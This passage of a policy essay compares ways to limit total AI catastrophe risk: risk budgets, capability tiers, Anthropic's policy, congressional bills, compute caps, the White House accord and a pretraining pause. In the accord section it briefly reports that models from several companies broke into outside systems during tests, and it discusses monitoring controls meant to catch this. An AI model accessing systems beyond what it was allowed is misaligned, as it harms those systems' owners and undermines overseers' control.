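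| Invented case | Share of each ordinary model | Catastrophes a year if r = 10⁻⁶ | Catastrophes a year if r = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal models | 5% | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| 40 equal models | 2.5% | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 19 equal models and one with ten times the exposure | 3.4% | 0.000029 | 0.029 |

A regulator who knew only the relative exposures could see that halving the risk from the most exposed model would cut the total by 17 per cent, while halving the risk from an ordinary one would cut it by less than 2 per cent. That is a good reason to inspect the most exposed model first.

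Twenty equally dangerous models each account for 5 per cent of their combined risk, whether that total is one catastrophe in 50,000 years or one in 50. This would be true even if none of them had any safeguards. Any collection of risks can be divided into shares this way, including risks that nobody has tried to control. A share of a risk budget is different because it sets a limit that a source can exceed.

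Capability tiers, unlike an apportionment of risk, let the total risk grow with the number of models. If a regulator limited the total to 0.001 catastrophes a year and divided it equally among twenty models, each would be allowed 5 × 10⁻⁵. With forty models, each would be allowed only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the developers of the original twenty would have to halve their models' risk. Under capability tiers, the twenty new models would get the same safeguards as the old ones, and the total risk would double.

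A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are one model sold as two products, and Anthropic updates both every few months. If each model got an equal part of the budget, a company could enlarge its allowance by giving one model two names. Dividing the budget by use would remove that incentive, but the regulator would need to know how much people use each model, and even the developer doesn't know that for an open-weight model, which anyone can copy.

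Capability tiers therefore affect relative risk but don't limit total risk. The automotive rule for adding safety levels doesn't limit it either, but the AI tiers are looser still because each company defines its own.

### Anthropic and everyone else's risk

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest acknowledgement by any developer that total risk matters, since it starts from the risk that all developers create together. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while the rest went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

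Anthropic changed where its own promises start, as Williams and Freund explain. It did not look for a total level of risk and a fair share of it, as its reasoning might suggest. Its old policy began with strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not have similar ones. Its new policy begins with weaker safeguards for future models and adds stronger ones if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

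One recommendation does vary with the number of other developers. The security that Anthropic thinks a highly capable model needs depends on who might steal it, and companies bound by a credible industry-wide regime need not treat one another as threats. A regime that covered more developers could therefore require less security from each. This adjustment for conditions outside the company applies only to theft, and it depends on a regime that doesn't exist yet.

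Anthropic may also defend a decision by marginal risk, which means arguing that its own models add relatively little given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
- set out the benefits of going ahead
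- describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk everyone else poses.

The argument can be sound for a single decision, but marginal risks do not add up to the total. Suppose twenty models would all give an attacker the same help, and attackers can switch freely between them. Together the models lead to 0.02 catastrophes a year. If any one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use the other nineteen and the rate would not change. Each developer could then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, so the reported risks would sum to zero rather than 0.02.

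When attackers can switch between developers, only a rule that applies to all the developers at once can reduce the total risk. River pollution is different, because closing one plant removes 5 kg a day whatever the other plants do.

Marginal reasoning can also let total risk rise gradually. If every developer thinks it acceptable to raise the existing risk by a tenth, twenty successive releases would multiply it by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, even though no single release looks reckless. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk partly addresses the problem, because readers could compare one report with the next, but the reports don't contain figures that would make an increase easier to see.

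### Promises to match competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do if its competitors behave well, or if it is far enough ahead not to worry about them:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
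| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to do at least as well | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means past the automated research threshold, so neither promise to delay applies to less advanced models. The conditions are also hard to meet, because a company seldom has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to build, and one rival with poor safeguards cancels the second promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

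The promise about a single better safeguard covers the most ordinary case, and Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a "race to the top". The promise resembles the best-performer rule for toxic air pollution. Applied to twelve AI companies, that rule would set the minimum standard at the average of the best five. If those five let through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent of dangerous requests, the average would be 3 per cent, and a company that let through 12 per cent would have to cut its rate by three-quarters.

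If Anthropic let through 3 per cent, the air rule would require no further reduction. Under its own promise, Anthropic would have to try for 1 per cent, provided the best company's method cost no more. The promise therefore sets a higher standard than the rule for existing plants, and is closer to the stricter rule for new ones.

Anthropic's promise is much weaker than the air rule in every other way. The air rule applies to every plant in the category, and the EPA can't use cost as a reason to lower the minimum. The promise binds only Anthropic, which also judges the evidence and the cost, and Anthropic wouldn't break it by making a sincere effort that failed. Plants report their emissions in the same units, but AI companies have no common test of their safeguards, so it could be hard to tell which company has the best ones.

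Under both rules, matching the best company achieves little if all the companies have poor safeguards. For air pollution, the later review of the remaining risk addresses this problem, and it has a numerical trigger. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar purpose and are far more frequent, but they have no such trigger. Neither rule limits the total risk, because matching a competitor's safeguards doesn't reduce the number of models.

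Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that competition for staff helps good practices spread, because companies become more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", and so not worth racing towards if the race also speeds up AI. They disagree about how much risk is tolerable, which a comparison between companies cannot settle.

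### A ceiling on risk

The most direct remedy would be for a government to set the total. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest a maximum level of risk that independent assessors would enforce. For example, companies would have to incur less than a 1 per cent existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or its future) a month. They think this is probably the ideal form of regulation, though it would take more preparation than their other proposals.

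Even a limit as explicit as 1 per cent a month needs a rule for dividing it among companies. A risk of 1 per cent a month comes to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent, over a year. If six companies each used up a separate 1 per cent allowance and their risks were independent, the yearly figure would be 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 51.5 per cent. To keep all six together within 1 per cent a month, a regulator would have to limit each company to about 0.17 per cent, and less if a seventh joined. The proposal would set a total risk only if the limit covered all companies together.

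It would also fail the test of linking safeguards to residual risk, at least for now. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the same group, that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would make unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to approve, and companies might gain approval without changing what they do. Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective assessments make the scheme less robust to an incompetent or malicious government.

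Assessors can correct a poor estimate of most risks after losses occur, but they cannot do so for extinction. If they put the risk at 0.1 per cent a month when it was 2 per cent, several years would probably pass without a catastrophe to reveal the error. A risk ceiling would still force companies and assessors to state a number in public, and a sudden change in that number would be hard to hide.

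### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main control | Direct limit on the pace of development |
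|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and power to block release | Yes |

A licensing system such as the MONITOR Act could in principle limit total risk. An agency could refuse a new model because those in use already accounted for all the tolerable risk, just as a state can't permit a new plant on a river that has no capacity for more pollution. But Congress or the agency would first have to set the limit. Without one, the agency would judge each model separately and could keep approving them however many were already in use.

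Westover also objects to approving models one at a time because releases aren't the only source of danger. A company that never releases a dangerous model might still discover a better training method and have it stolen. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He acknowledges that regulators could hold models back for too long, which would delay their benefits or let an adversary get ahead.

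A law could also grade duties by the size of the developer. The original FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, did this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If large developers have the most users, the heaviest duties would fall on models like the one with a 34 per cent share in the example. But a small company can release a capable model with no safeguards, and the company's size would then be a poor guide to the model's share.

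Only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit activity. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies increase capabilities or limit their "inputs to the development of frontier models". Inputs such as computing power are much easier to measure than risk. A statute that explicitly names inputs would also avoid the legal problem that defeated the cap on stormwater flow at Accotink Creek.

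A bound on growth still doesn't cap the level that capabilities reach. If they grow half as fast, models become dangerous later, but just as many companies may eventually build them. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest practical weakness to be that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost immediately, but these would respond to a danger that somebody had already noticed.

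Liability could restrain activity without anyone setting a total. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If this meant strict liability, a developer would have to weigh the harm that remained despite its precautions before releasing another model. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei prefers a negligence rule, which would leave a careful company free to ignore the residual risk of each extra model. Strict liability would also be limited, because no company could pay damages greater than its assets after a catastrophe.

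Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's reasoning about collective action gives it a particular duty to support strong regulation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to prevent. In an essay the following month, Amodei asked for more, including mandatory outside testing, a government power to block models, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Williams and Freund's criticism therefore fits the October draft better than the November essay.

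### Capping research

Some proposals would limit the research that produces dangerous models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, subject to an audit, and then to shift most of that power away from making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They expect that delay to be too short by itself and would use the time to arrange something more durable.

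Auditors can check computing power, so a limit on the share spent on improving capabilities is closer to a pollution permit than any rule about safeguards is. But a percentage doesn't cap the amount. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on improving capabilities. If it cut that to 15 per cent and its total computing power then grew a little over fourfold, it would be doing as much of this research as before. One of Westover's suggestions avoids this by fixing the limit at 10 per cent of what companies were spending at the end of 2026.

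*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that helps to show what a regulator can and can't decide without knowing the total risk. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Under the model's standard assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the probability starts at 25 per cent, the same policy cuts it to 14 per cent.

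In both cases the policy is within one percentage point of the best of the rules Gan tested that also take computing power from capabilities research. A regulator unsure whether the danger was 25 or 75 per cent could therefore choose the same policy. But it would still not know whether the outcome was acceptable, and few people would accept a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe just because it was the best available.

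Opponents fear that limits on American companies would let China overtake them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for example if export controls fail. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the more basic complaint that people favour "pacing" AI without agreeing on what it means or how anyone would enforce it. Limits on capabilities, computing power and risk are different, and a company could meet one while breaching another.

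### The White House accord

Six companies have already agreed to a set of dates. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and met officials on 3 December to settle when they would carry it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
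- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The controls have a narrow purpose. They should monitor the alignment of models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is sensible because models from several companies have broken into outside systems during tests. A common minimum would also make it harder for the least careful of the six to set the pace, the outcome Anthropic says it fears.

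A minimum standard for controls governs how carefully companies act, so the six companies could meet it while releasing twice as many models. The word "internal" also allows each company to have a different minimum. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Developers outside the accord have made no such pledges.

The auditors may matter more than the standards. If all six used the same definitions, they could count the models in use inside and outside each company, record how widely people use them, and report how often the controls fail. A regulator would need these figures to estimate relative shares of the risk, but the accord's published deadlines do not require the auditors to collect them.

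### Six weeks without training

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. This delay is separate from the pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on the same day.

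Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while its other research and everyone else's continue, so the date when such capabilities first appear hardly changes.

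Anthropic's other experiment might do more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A wait of this kind slows every round in which one model helps to build the next, so the delays accumulate:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
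|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the longer wait assumes the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small without stopping development.

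Lifland's forecast of two to three days counts only the time lost, but Anthropic's stated aim was to use that time. In the invented figures from earlier, twenty models together cause 0.02 catastrophes a year, so delaying them all by three days avoids about 0.00016 of a catastrophe. If Anthropic spends six weeks halving the risk from its own model, one of the twenty, it avoids 0.0005 of a catastrophe in every year that the model is in use. Anthropic has not measured the actual reduction.
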